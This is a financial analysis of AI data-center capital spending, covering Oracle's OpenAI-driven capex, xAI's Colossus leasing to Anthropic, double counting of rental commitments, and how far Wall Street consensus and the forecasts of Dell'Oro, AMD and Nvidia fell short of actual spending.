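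xAI's plans are easier to follow in chips than in dollars. At the end of 2025 its two Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, had computing power equal to about 550,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, Epoch AI estimates. In 2026 xAI was aiming to expand Colossus 2 alone to about 1.4 million. It also became a landlord, renting all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

Anthropic's rent to SpaceX is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Three years of rent would come to $45 billion, but either side can cancel the agreement on 90 days' notice, so less than $4 billion of that is firm at any moment. By October, Anthropic had signed further deals with SpaceX that brought the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029.

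### Oracle's capex and the OpenAI contract

Oracle publishes audited accounts, so its guidance can be tested in the same way as the big four's. In June 2025 it expected capex of more than $25 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended in May 2026. It raised the figure to about $35 billion in September and about $50 billion in December. It spent $55.7 billion (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*), 11% above the December figure. The error against the original $25 billion was 123%, compared with 22% for Amazon's and Alphabet's first guidance for 2025.

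Between the June and September forecasts, Oracle's backlog, the value of signed contracts that it has not yet fulfilled, rose from about $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $455 billion three months later. The increase of $317 billion is close to the size of the OpenAI contract, and Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?* attributed it mainly to companies that develop language models. Oracle has to install the chips before it can charge for them, so new capex followed. Baron Fung of the market research firm Dell'Oro Group said in *Data Center Capex Surges 57 Percent in 2025 as AI Deployments Accelerate* (2026) that Oracle more than tripled its data center capex in 2025 as it built for Stargate.

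The $300 billion contract is very large for a company of Oracle's size. OpenAI's main cloud contracts typically run for five to eight years, so it would bring in $38 billion to $60 billion a year. Oracle's cloud infrastructure business brought in $18.1 billion in fiscal 2026. The backlog has since grown to $664 billion, and OpenAI may account for as much as 45% of it. If OpenAI needed less capacity or could not pay for it, Oracle would have reason to cut its capex sharply. No other member of the big five depends this much on one customer.

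Oracle's capex from June to August 2026 was $28.45 billion, more than half of what it spent in the entire previous fiscal year. Customer prepayments covered about $10.5 billion of that, leaving Oracle a net outlay of $17.97 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

Some customers supply the chips themselves. Oracle (2026) told investors that the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts totaled $75 billion by June 2026. Oracle's capex excludes customer-supplied chips, even though they run in its data centers, so it is becoming a less complete measure of what Oracle builds. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, asked analysts in September to separate what Oracle spends on capex from how fast its business can grow.

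### Announced sites and running capacity

Companies usually describe an AI data center by the electric power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. OpenAI had 0.2 GW of running capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Capacity has roughly tripled each year, but it remains small compared with the planned capacity of the sites OpenAI has announced.

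The developer Crusoe owns Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, and leases it to Oracle, which rents the capacity to OpenAI. In March 2025 Crusoe planned eight buildings with 1.2 GW of power and expected to energize the last of them in mid-2026. By September 2026 Oracle had delivered six of the eight, with 618 MW, or 75% of the total capacity. That implies about 824 MW for all eight, which is below 1.2 GW probably mostly because Oracle leaves out cooling and other overhead. The last two buildings seem to be a few months late, although a building can have power well before its servers are ready. Oracle installed 131,000 AI chips at Abilene from June to August, almost twice as many as in the previous quarter.

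Oracle's next campus of about a gigawatt is in Shackelford County, Texas. In September Oracle reported good progress there but no delivered capacity. It expected to deliver its first systems with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, apparently for this site, between September and November.

In August 2026 OpenAI secured up to about 8 GW of computing capacity in Pike County, Ohio, more than four times everything it had running at the end of 2025. The first 0.8 GW should arrive by 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), so none of the site was due to run in 2026. The 10 GW in the headline of Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, probably includes all the power for the campus.

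Abilene suggests that once construction is under way, builders can keep close to the announced schedule. But Stargate's partners spent money more slowly than the project's first announcement implied. From June 2025 to August 2026, Oracle's capex for all its customers was $84 billion. Other partners were spending too, but it is hard to see how $100 billion could have gone into Stargate "immediately".

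### Counting the same servers twice

When a laboratory commits to rent capacity, the company that owns the data center usually reports the cost of building it as capex. Adding the laboratory's commitment to the owner's capex counts the same equipment twice.

Adding OpenAI's commitments to Oracle's capex counts the same equipment twice, as the six finished buildings at Abilene show. Oracle delivered about 2 GW of AI capacity in its last fiscal year and the following quarter combined, while spending $84 billion, or roughly $42 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the 618 MW at Abilene cost it about $26 billion. This is a crude estimate, since some of the money went on equipment for later sites and Oracle leases the buildings. Oracle's capex includes the $26 billion. OpenAI's rent for the same servers is part of its $300 billion contract with Oracle, and so part of the totals that OpenAI gives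 investors. That rent has to repay the $26 billion and cover electricity, staff, interest and Oracle's profit, so the combined total would count $26 billion of equipment as $52 billion or more.

The overlap is large across the industry. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon are the suppliers for about $850 billion of the $1.57 trillion in contracts that AIStockWire counts. Epoch AI estimates that the big five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including much of what OpenAI and Anthropic use.

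A rental commitment may also involve no new building. xAI had already built Colossus 1 when Anthropic agreed to rent it, so the contract added billions of dollars to Anthropic's commitments without adding any servers. The safer way to total the industry's spending is to count each asset once, in the accounts of the company that buys it. The big five's capex alone would understate that total, because SpaceX, CoreWeave and SoftBank's SB Energy also build for the laboratories.

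## Wall Street estimates against what was spent

Wall Street analysts forecast each year's capex before the companies give any guidance for it. These early forecasts have been far too low. Spending exceeded the consensus estimate from the start of the year by about 30% in 2024 and 44% in 2025, and will probably exceed it by more than 40% in 2026.

### How analysts estimate capex

An analyst who follows a company keeps a model of its accounts, with a line for capex in each of the next few years. If the company has given guidance for a year, the analyst usually starts from that figure and adjusts it a little. For years without guidance, a common method is to forecast revenue and multiply it by capital intensity, which is the share of revenue that the company spends on capex:

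capex estimate = expected revenue × expected capital intensity

In February 2026, Chalfin and Pugh expected Amazon's capex to equal about 25% of its sales that year. Amazon's capex guidance was $200 billion, which at that ratio implies sales of about $800 billion.

Capital intensity, the ratio of capex to revenue, can change by half in a year at companies this large, though their revenue rarely does. When Chalfin and Pugh (2025), in *Technology*, made their first forecast for 2026, Oracle's ratio for the latest quarter was 57%. Three months later they expected 86% for the year. An analyst who forecast Oracle's revenue perfectly but kept the ratio at 57% would have estimated capex a third lower than one who used 86%. Chalfin and Pugh expected Microsoft's ratio to rise from 45% to 47%, so keeping it at 45% would have lowered the capex estimate by only 4%.

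The method therefore works well while spending grows in line with revenue. If an analyst expects revenue to rise by 15% and capital intensity by a twentieth, estimated capex growth is about 21%, close to what analysts expected at the start of 2024 and 2025.

### Estimates for 2024 and 2025

At the start of each of those years, consensus estimates implied capex growth of roughly 20%, but actual growth exceeded 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Vanguard's yearly figures for hyperscalers allow a rough conversion of these growth rates into dollars.

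| Year | Consensus at the start of the year | Spent | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $185 billion (+20%) | $241 billion (+56%) | +30% |
| 2025 | about $289 billion (+20%) | $416 billion (+73%) | +44% |

The conversion is rough because Goldman Sachs and Vanguard may not count exactly the same companies, and analysts in January do not yet have final figures for the previous year.

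Estimates for single companies were just as far off. S&P Global (2025) reported that by November 2024, analysts had raised their consensus estimate for Alphabet's 2024 capex by almost $15 billion since the start of the year, to $51.5 billion, which implies an initial estimate of about $37 billion. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion, about 42% more than that initial estimate.

Analysts expected Alphabet to spend $58.7 billion in 2025. The company's first guidance, in February, was $75 billion, which S&P Global called significantly ahead of consensus. Alphabet spent $91.5 billion, so the consensus was about $33 billion too low and the company's own guidance was too low by about half that amount.

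In 2024, Morgan Stanley's analysts expected the big four to spend about $300 billion in 2025: $96.4 billion at Amazon, $89.9 billion at Microsoft, $62.6 billion at Alphabet and $52.3 billion at Meta, as Data Center Dynamics reported. The four spent $416 billion including finance leases, or 38% more. Each company spent more than forecast, from 31% more at Microsoft to 46% more at Alphabet. Leases may account for part of the gap at Amazon and Microsoft, but not at Alphabet, whose capex excludes them.

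In February 2025, the companies presented plans that added up to more than $320 billion, a total that surprised the market, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). Analysts then raised their estimates, but not by enough. Nguyen and Bary's *A $400 billion bonanza?* reported that the consensus for the big four in late August was $350 billion. Actual spending was 19% higher. Some of that gap comes from definitions, because the same consensus figures imply $235 billion for 2024, while the total with finance leases was $251 billion. Scaling the estimate up to match leaves an error of about 11%, which is large for a forecast made with four months of the year left.

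### How the 2026 consensus rose

Barton's investor note *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle* put the consensus estimate for 2026 capital expenditure at $518 billion after third-quarter results in 2025. That was 65% above its level at the start of the year, which implies an estimate of about $314 billion then. Goldman Sachs reported the consensus as $465 billion just before those results and $527 billion in December.

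The largest jump came with the next round of results, when the consensus rose by $127 billion to reach $667 billion by late February 2026 (Cingari, *AI Overdrive*, 2026). Kharkov later gave $755 billion in *Brian Sozzi*, and Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gave $794 billion in August.

| Date | Consensus for 2026 | Change from the previous figure |
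|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $314 billion | – |
| October 2025, before third-quarter results | $465 billion | +48% |
| December 2025 | $527 billion | +13% |
| January 2026, before fourth-quarter results | $540 billion | +2% |
| February 2026 | $667 billion | +24% |
| By June 2026 | $755 billion | +13% |
| August 2026 | $794 billion | +5% |

From October 2025 to August 2026, analysts raised their estimate by $329 billion, or 71%. The August estimate was more than two and a half times the estimate from the start of 2025.

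These revisions are comparable only if the figures cover the same companies. Goldman Sachs' research in September 2026 covered Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to 赵 in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*. The earlier figures probably cover the same five. Goldman Sachs put hyperscaler capex for the third quarter of 2025 at $106 billion. The big four alone spent about $114 billion that quarter including leases, so Goldman Sachs cannot have used that total. Counting only cash purchases for Microsoft lowers the four's spending to about $99 billion, which leaves a plausible $7 billion for Oracle. The growth rates published with the February and June estimates also imply nearly the same total for 2025, about $412 billion.

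However, the estimates seem to have started including leases between February and August. In February the midpoints of the guidance from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta totaled $505 billion, leaving $162 billion of the consensus for Microsoft and Oracle. If Oracle's share was about $50 billion, analysts expected about $112 billion from Microsoft. That is less than the $118 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 including leases, so they were almost certainly forecasting only its cash purchases. By August about $237 billion of the consensus was left for the two companies, which fits Microsoft's guidance of $175 billion including leases.

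Microsoft's leases and unpaid equipment came to about $35 billion in 2025. If a similar amount entered the 2026 consensus when Microsoft began giving guidance for the calendar year, the true revision since October 2025 was about 63% instead of 71%. That is still a very large revision for a forecast made at most 15 months ahead.

In January 2026, analysts expected spending to grow 35% that year, according to the news site Aigazine, compared with the roughly 20% growth they had forecast a year earlier. But spending also sped up. If the five companies spend the $794 billion that analysts expected in August, the January estimate will have been too low by 47%, or by about 41% without the change in how Microsoft is counted. According to 中财网's *北美云厂资本开支翻倍 AI算力链迎全球共振* (2026), FactSet's estimate in early November for the big four alone was $720 billion. That was at the bottom of the range the companies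 had given in October.

Other totals published in the same weeks cover different companies. In late January, *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) gave a 2026 consensus of almost $500 billion for a group that included Apple but not Oracle. That is at least $40 billion less than the January figure in the table, so comparing it with February's $667 billion would overstate the revision.

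The consensus omits private companies and most foreign ones and includes spending unrelated to AI, so even a correct consensus would not predict total AI investment. Goldman Sachs adjusted for this by adding other companies and subtracting what hyperscalers spent in 2022, before the boom. It estimated AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States.

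### Barron's comparison with the past decade

Analysts revise their capex estimates in ordinary years too, so a large revision is not remarkable in itself. To measure how unusual the recent revisions are, the financial weekly Barron's compared the first consensus estimates for a fiscal year with later ones, using more than ten years of forecasts for the big five. Dow Jones published the results in August 2026 in *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*.

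Estimates for fiscal 2027 had risen by an average of 183% across the five companies. The average revision over the past decade was 33%.

| Company | Revision of the fiscal 2027 estimate |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | +266%, from $82 billion to $301 billion |
| Oracle | +262% |
| Meta | +162% |
| Amazon | +147% |
| Microsoft | +78% |

This was the largest upward revision in at least ten years for each of the five companies. The first estimate of Alphabet's 2027 spending, $82 billion, was less than the company went on to spend in 2025.

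The 183% is a simple average, so Oracle gets the same weight as Amazon, which is several times larger. I/O Fund, an investment research firm, listed the 2027 consensus for the big four that same month: $284.8 billion for Alphabet, $256.5 billion for Amazon, $207.6 billion for Microsoft and $185.6 billion for Meta. Working back from those figures with Barron's percentages gives a total of about $370 billion for the first estimates, against $934.5 billion for the current ones, an increase of roughly 150%. Microsoft's revision is the smallest partly because its fiscal 2027 began in July 2026, so its estimate covers an earlier period, with lower spending, than the others' calendar 2027.

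Barron's measured how much analysts revised their estimates, which may differ from how wrong those estimates prove to be. If the companies cut their plans, the first estimates for 2027 will prove more accurate than they look now. Analysts were already raising their capex estimates by 33% in a typical year before most of the AI boom, so their forecasts started too low even then, and the problem has since become much worse.

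Much of the increase in the 2027 estimate came within a few months. In January 2026, 赵 reported a combined consensus of $1.14 trillion for 2026 and 2027, of which about $600 billion was for 2027. Analysts added $162 billion during the following earnings season, according to Longport's *$667 billion frenzy! Giant AI spending approaches its peak*. By June the estimate was $920 billion, according to 龙's *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. It passed $1 trillion in August, about two-thirds above the January figure for 2027. By early November the consensus for the big four, excluding Oracle, had reached $1.04 trillion, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026).

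### The slowdown that analysts kept expecting

The estimates were low in the same way each time. Analysts accepted that spending was growing fast but expected the growth to fade within a few quarters.

In December 2025 Goldman Sachs reported that consensus estimates implied hyperscaler capex growth would slow from 75% year over year in the third quarter of 2025 to 49% in the fourth and 25% by the end of 2026. In February 2026 analysts still expected growth to start slowing in the second half of the year. But by Fitzgerald's count, the big four spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so growth was faster than when analysts had predicted the slowdown.

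Yearly estimates followed the same pattern. The 2027 growth rates in the first two rows for 2026 below are approximate because they come from the combined totals above.

| Date of estimate | Growth expected in the current year | Growth expected in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, big four | 49% | 15% |
| January 2026, big five | 35% | about 11% |
| February 2026, big five | 62% | about 14% |
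| June 2026, big five | 84% | 22% |

In August 2025 analysts thought Microsoft would add only $7 billion to its capex in 2026, and Alphabet and Amazon $9 billion each. They also expected capital intensity to peak that year. After the companies issued guidance for 2026, analysts raised their estimates for that year by far more than these amounts and moved the expected slowdown to 2027. FactSet observed in July 2026 that the expected peak in growth kept moving later. The longer-range consensus that Vanguard compiled also shows growth slowing, with spending almost flat from 2027 to 2030.

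The way analysts build their estimates largely explains this, though psychology and incentives may also play a part. They base the current year's estimate on guidance, which already includes the latest increase, and the next year's more on revenue and past capital intensity. When capex is growing much faster than revenue, combining the two methods produces a forecast slowdown that starts about where guidance ends.

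Analysts still had good reason to expect growth to slow. Capex cannot outgrow revenue forever, and in February 2026 consensus estimates already put it at about 92% of the hyperscalers' cash from operations. But the analysts' method gave them little information about when growth would slow.

### Forecasters who called the consensus too low

In August 2025, analysts at Roth Capital Partners called the $402 billion consensus for the big four's 2026 capex conservative, noting that it implied an increase of about $50 billion, after increases of $81 billion in 2024 and an expected $115 billion in 2025. The October 2026 guidance was about 80% above that consensus.

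Higher forecasts also had to be revised. Chalfin and Pugh forecast $602 billion for the big five in November 2025 and about $620 billion in January 2026, then raised their estimate by 21% within about a month, to about $750 billion in February. Their estimates for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had been well above consensus, but the guidance from all three was higher still.

Goldman Sachs came closer in December 2025 by using a different method. Its strategists compared AI capex, then 0.8% of GDP, with earlier investment booms that had peaked at 1.5% or more. They calculated that matching the telecom boom of the late 1990s would take $700 billion in 2026, and said spending could exceed the $527 billion consensus by as much as $200 billion. The resulting $727 billion was much closer than the consensus to the August estimate of $794 billion, but it was the top of a range and Goldman Sachs did not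 forecast it. Its upside case in February was $700–725 billion, which the consensus had passed by June.

Estimates for 2027 have also risen. Morgan Stanley raised its total from $950 billion to more than $1.1 trillion after one round of results, 龙 reported. Goldman Sachs raised its forecast from $1.1 trillion in June to $1.2 trillion in September, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). Knowing that the consensus was too low was useful, but estimating the size of the gap was much harder.

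### What the consensus adds to guidance

Analysts follow company guidance, so they repeat its errors. In April 2025, their consensus estimate for Amazon's capex that year was $105 billion, according to S&P Global, the same figure Jassy's comments had implied in February. Amazon spent $128 billion in cash, $23 billion more than both estimates.

The timing of revisions also shows that analysts depend on company guidance. Between mid-December 2025 and the start of the next round of results, the 2026 consensus rose by $13 billion. During that round it rose by $127 billion, as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta gave their first figures for the year. Amazon's $200 billion was "well ahead of Wall Street estimates", according to Fortune (2026). Analysts make their own forecasts mainly for years without guidance, and their largest errors were in those years.

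The record is also short and covers only years in which spending boomed. Goldman Sachs' comparison begins in 2024, so it leaves out 2023. Analysts who followed Meta's first guidance for that year would have started with estimates that were too high.

The published consensus also differs somewhat from what investors believe. In September 2026 Goldman Sachs described its own higher forecast for 2027 as closer to what professional investors expected. But Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its 2026 guidance to as much as $205 billion, which suggests that investors had not fully expected the increase, though some may have sold because they disliked the spending.

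Quarterly spending has sometimes been lower than analysts expected. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft spent slightly less than they expected, while Amazon spent far more, according to 中财网's *海外云厂商AI投入加速 云业务收入超预期* (2026). In January to March 2026, Microsoft spent $31.9 billion, 9% less than the consensus of $34.9 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *What happened on Big Tech earnings night?*. Microsoft told investors the same evening to expect $190 billion for the year, so the shortfall did not signal a slowdown.

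## Five-year forecasts by research firms and chip makers

The research firm Dell'Oro Group has the best record to check because it has forecast worldwide data center capex twice a year since before ChatGPT's release. In early 2022 it forecast $350 billion for 2026, and it now forecasts more than $1 trillion. AMD and Nvidia have a reason to forecast high because they sell chips to data centers, but their forecasts since late 2023 have been more accurate than Dell'Oro's.

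### Dell'Oro's forecasts since 2022

Dell'Oro counts spending on servers, storage, networks and buildings by all kinds of owners, including hyperscalers, telephone companies and ordinary businesses. Its total is therefore much larger than hyperscaler capex, although it seems to exclude spending such as Amazon's warehouses. Dell'Oro put the big four's data-center spending at over $340 billion in 2025, according to Lightwave's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*. Their total capex that year was $416 billion.

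Dell'Oro put worldwide data-center capital spending at $241 billion in 2022, $260 billion in 2023 and $455 billion in 2024. Spending grew 57% in 2025, to about $714 billion.

| Edition | Forecast | Yearly growth | Implied for 2026 | Error if 2026 comes to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | $350 billion by 2026 | 10% | $350 billion | +186% |
| Mid-2022 | $377 billion by 2026 | Not given | $377 billion | +165% |
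| January 2023 | $400 billion by 2027 | 11% | $360 billion | +178% |
| July 2023 | Over $500 billion by 2027 | 15% | $435 billion | +130% |
| January 2024 | Growth rate to 2028 only | 18% | $427 billion | +134% |
| July 2024 | Growth rate to 2028 only | 24% | $496 billion | +102% |
| January 2025 | Over $1 trillion by 2029 | 21% | $564 billion | +77% |
| July 2025 | $1.2 trillion by 2029 | 21% | $677 billion | +48% |
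| January 2026 | $1.7 trillion by 2030 | about 19% | Close to $1 trillion | Close to zero |
| July 2026 | Over $3 trillion by 2030 | about 33% | Over $1 trillion | – |

Most editions have a target year other than 2026, so the fourth column estimates 2026 figures by assuming steady growth. The July 2025 estimate, for example, removes three years of 21% growth from the 2029 target: $1.2 trillion ÷ 1.21³ = $677 billion. The estimates for the two 2024 editions start from $260 billion in 2023 and apply the growth rate. The last two growth rates are calculated from the $714 billion spent in 2025.

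The forecast errors are probably at least this large, because in March 2026 Dell'Oro Group expected growth of more than 50% for the year, which would bring the total to at least $1.07 trillion.

AI entered the forecasts gradually. Dell'Oro Group (2022) expected hyperscalers to double their data center spending in five years, partly to build AI infrastructure for "new applications such as the metaverse". By August 2022 it had raised its forecast of global data center capital expenditure in 2026 to $377 billion, according to Lightwave's *Dell'Oro predicts global data center capex to reach $377 billion by 2026* (2022). The next announcement, Dell'Oro Group's *Hybrid Cloud Will Generate Market Growth Opportunities* (2023), came ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and did not mention AI. Dell'Oro expected growth to come from companies splitting their work between their own servers and rented ones.

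In July 2023 Dell'Oro named AI as the reason spending would pass half a trillion dollars by 2027. But Dell'Oro Group's *Near-Term Cloud and Enterprise Capex Growth Expected to Decelerate* (2023) also predicted slower growth in the near term while customers absorbed what they had already bought. That was right for 2023, when spending grew by only 4%, according to Telecompetitor's *Strong Data Center Capex Forecast Driven by AI*. Dell'Oro Group's *AI is the Catalyst for Data Center Spending* (2024) raised the forecast growth rate from 15% to 18%, but the implied figure for 2026 hardly changed because the weak year had left a lower starting point than expected.

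Spending then exceeded $400 billion in 2024 and $500 billion in 2025, although Dell'Oro had forecast both for 2027. In Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2029* (2025), Baron Fung, who runs the research, cited the $500 billion Stargate project as one reason for confidence in long-term growth. Spending now looks likely to reach $1 trillion in 2026, three years earlier than forecast.

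Dell'Oro Group's July 2025 forecast, *Data Center Capex to Grow at 21 Percent CAGR Through 2029* (2025), allowed for a short slowdown in 2026, so the firm's own forecast for that year may have been lower than the $677 billion in the table. The big four's data center capex instead rose 78% in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2026), slightly faster than the 76% for 2025 as a whole. Fung warned that customers may have brought some of this spending forward to avoid later price increases.

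Five years is a long time to forecast, but two of Dell'Oro's three one-year forecasts for 2023 to 2025 were low too:

- For 2023 it expected single-digit growth, in Dell'Oro Group's *Cloud and Enterprise Spending to Decelerate to Single-Digit Growth in 2023* (2023), and growth was 4%.
- For 2024 it expected 11%, in Dell'Oro Group's *Near-Term Cloud and Enterprise Digestion Persists* (2023), and growth was 51%.
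- For 2025 it expected 30%, according to CIO Dive, and growth was 57%.

With the previous year's spending as a common base, the last two forecasts were too low by 36% and 21%. Wall Street's errors for hyperscaler capex in the same years were 30% and 44%. The 2025 comparison is favorable to Dell'Oro because it made its forecast in March, after the companies had given guidance, while the Wall Street estimate dates from the start of the year.

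### Starting level and growth rate

A forecast of this kind can be too low because the forecaster started from too low a figure, or because spending then grew faster than expected. The two errors multiply:

actual ÷ forecast = (actual starting level ÷ assumed starting level) × (actual growth ÷ forecast growth)

Growth here means the multiple by which spending rises over the whole period.

The starting level can be wrong because Dell'Oro revises its past figures. It first estimated 2023 spending at $260 billion. A year later, Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex Surged 51 Percent to $455 Billion in 2024* (2025) implied a 2023 total of about $301 billion, 16% more. Dell'Oro may have found spending it had missed or started to count more kinds of spending.

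The January 2022 forecast is the most straightforward to test because its target year was 2026. It started from $218 billion in 2021, according to *Data centre spending to increase 61% by 2026* (Bicheno, 2022). If the 16% revision also applies to 2021, the true starting level was about $243 billion. The July 2024 forecast presumably started from the $260 billion that Dell'Oro had published for 2023 a few months earlier.

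| Edition | Actual ÷ forecast for 2026 | Due to starting level | Due to growth | Yearly growth, forecast and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 2.86 | 1.11 | 2.56 | 10% and 33% |
| July 2024 | 2.02 | 1.16 | 1.74 | 24% and 49% |

The starting level accounts for about 10% of the 2022 error and 21% of the 2024 error, and growth accounts for the rest. These shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale so that the two factors add up to the whole. The 10% could be too high. Without the revision, Dell'Oro's later figures give $210 billion for 2021, slightly less than the firm had assumed, and growth would then explain the whole 2022 error.

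Dell'Oro could correct its starting level of spending with each new edition, but its forecast of annual growth barely changed between 2024 and the end of 2025. Dell'Oro Group's *Worldwide Data Center Capex to Grow at a 24 Percent CAGR* (2024) had raised the forecast from 18% to 24%. Spending then grew by 51% in 2024, and in January 2025 Dell'Oro lowered the forecast to 21%.

In July 2025, Dell'Oro kept its forecast of 21% annual growth but raised its 2029 spending forecast from $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion. At that growth rate, the January forecast implies 2024 spending of about $386 billion. In March, Dell'Oro put 2024 spending at $455 billion, which would grow to $1.18 trillion after five years at 21%. Almost all of the July increase therefore came from the higher 2024 figure. Both 2029 forecasts are round numbers, so the match may be less exact than it looks, but there is no sign that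 Dell'Oro had become more optimistic about growth.

Dell'Oro mistakenly expected growth to fall from above 50% to about 20% almost at once. It could reasonably have forecast some decrease after a very strong year, since percentage growth usually falls as a market gets larger.

### The 2030 forecast

In January 2026 Dell'Oro expected spending of close to $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.7 trillion in 2030, according to Fibre Systems' *Data centre capex to hit $1.7tn by 2030*. Six months later it expected over $3 trillion in 2030. Unlike the 2025 revision, this one came almost entirely from faster expected growth after 2026, which rose from about 14% a year to about 32%, while the expected total for 2026 changed little.

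In Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* (2026), Fung attributed the increase to higher capex guidance from hyperscalers, higher projections of the electric power available to data centers, and higher commodity costs. Higher commodity costs raise the dollar total without adding computing capacity, and Dell'Oro has not said how much of the increase they explain. Sales of data center chips and components grew 182% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center IT Semiconductor and Component Revenue Surged 182 Percent* (2026), but that figure reflects both prices and volumes.

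Some of the increase may also come from a change in coverage. The July 2026 edition has a new category for AI laboratories and neoclouds. It also lists colocation companies, which rent out data-center space and were not among the customer groups listed a year earlier. If Dell'Oro did not previously count all of this spending, the two forecasts for 2030 are not quite comparable.

Dell'Oro thinks the big four could account for about half of the $3 trillion total in 2030, or $1.5 trillion. Analysts already expect them to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027. Reaching $1.5 trillion from there would take growth of only about 13% a year, or a little more because Dell'Oro excludes some of their capex. If the 2027 consensus is right, even a $3 trillion total would imply a sharp slowdown at the largest companies. Other projections for 2030 use different definitions and vary widely.

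### AMD's estimates of the AI chip market

AMD, which competes with Nvidia, publishes estimates of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing in AI data centers. These estimates cover sales by all suppliers, so they are comparable with one another but not directly with Dell'Oro's totals.

The first forecast came in June 2023, when AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expected the AI chip market to grow from $30 billion that year to $150 billion in 2027, as insideHPC (2023) reported. Six months later, Reuters' *AMD forecasts $45 billion AI chip market this year* (2023) reported that AMD put the 2023 market at $45 billion, and Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast* (2023) reported that the company expected more than $400 billion in 2027.

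| Date | Starting level | Forecast | Yearly growth | Error if AMD's 2026 estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $30 billion in 2023 | $150 billion in 2027 | 50% | +190% |
| December 2023 | $45 billion in 2023 | $400 billion in 2027 | 70% | +9% |
| By June 2025 | Not given | $500 billion in 2028 | 60% | +29% |
| July 2026 | $200 billion in 2025 | $1.4 trillion in 2030 | Over 45% | – |

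AMD's December 2023 revision multiplied its 2027 forecast by 2.67. The higher starting level contributed a factor of 1.5 and faster growth a factor of 1.78, so the starting level mattered more than it did in Dell'Oro's errors. AMD had raised its estimate of the 2023 market by half in six months, which suggests how little anyone knew about the market's size in mid-2023.

In June 2025 Su expected the market to exceed her earlier figure of $500 billion for 2028 (King, 2025, *AMD says new chips can top Nvidia's in booming AI chip field*). That November AMD forecast more than $1 trillion for 2030. The 2030 figure covers all the data center products AMD sells, according to CRN Asia's *AMD sees 'very clear path' to double-digit share* (2025), so it doesn't belong in the table.

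The current estimate comes from slides that AMD (2026) presented in July. In addition to the $1.4 trillion for accelerators, AMD expects the market for all data center central processors (CPUs), including those that work alongside accelerators, to grow from about $26 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2030. Su said her $500 billion figure now "looks conservative", according to Futurum's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026).

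The last column of the table is based on AMD's own numbers and assumes that accelerator sales grow at a constant annual rate from $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030, reaching about $436 billion in 2027 and $643 billion in 2028. A slump in 2027 would make the December 2023 forecast too high.

Nvidia's sales provide a partial check on AMD's forecasts. *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers was $48.7 billion in the June quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of $195 billion from one supplier and one group of customers, although it may include networking equipment. AMD's June 2023 forecast of $150 billion for the entire market in 2027 was clearly far too low.

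### Nvidia's trillion-dollar forecasts

Nvidia forecasts its customers' data center spending rather than the number of chips they will buy. At the company's GTC conference in March 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he expected data center spending to reach $1 trillion a year by 2028. Dell'Oro had forecast in February 2025 that spending would reach that level by 2029. Huang's date was closer but still about two years too late.

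Nvidia forecasts $3 trillion to $4 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2030. When its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, gave this figure in August 2025, it was unclear whether she meant a single year or a total over several, but in November she described it as annual. Dell'Oro's forecast in January 2026 was barely half as high, but by July Dell'Oro had raised it to the bottom of Nvidia's range. Nvidia's forecast is still higher, because it covers AI alone while Dell'Oro's covers all data centers.

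### Whether the sellers came closer

There is good reason to distrust these forecasts, which AMD usually announces when it launches new chips. It presented the $1 trillion figure to investors alongside its own revenue and profit targets, in a release with "$1 Trillion Compute Market" in the title (AMD, 2025). As a small supplier, AMD had a particular interest in a large market. In December 2023 it expected to sell only about $2 billion of AI chips the following year, so its share price depended heavily on how large the market might become.

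Nvidia benefits more directly. Chen calculates that Nvidia received 26.8 cents of every dollar the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. At the June rate, an extra $100 billion of capex would bring Nvidia about $27 billion. Customers that believe a forecast of rapid growth may also order earlier because they fear a shortage.

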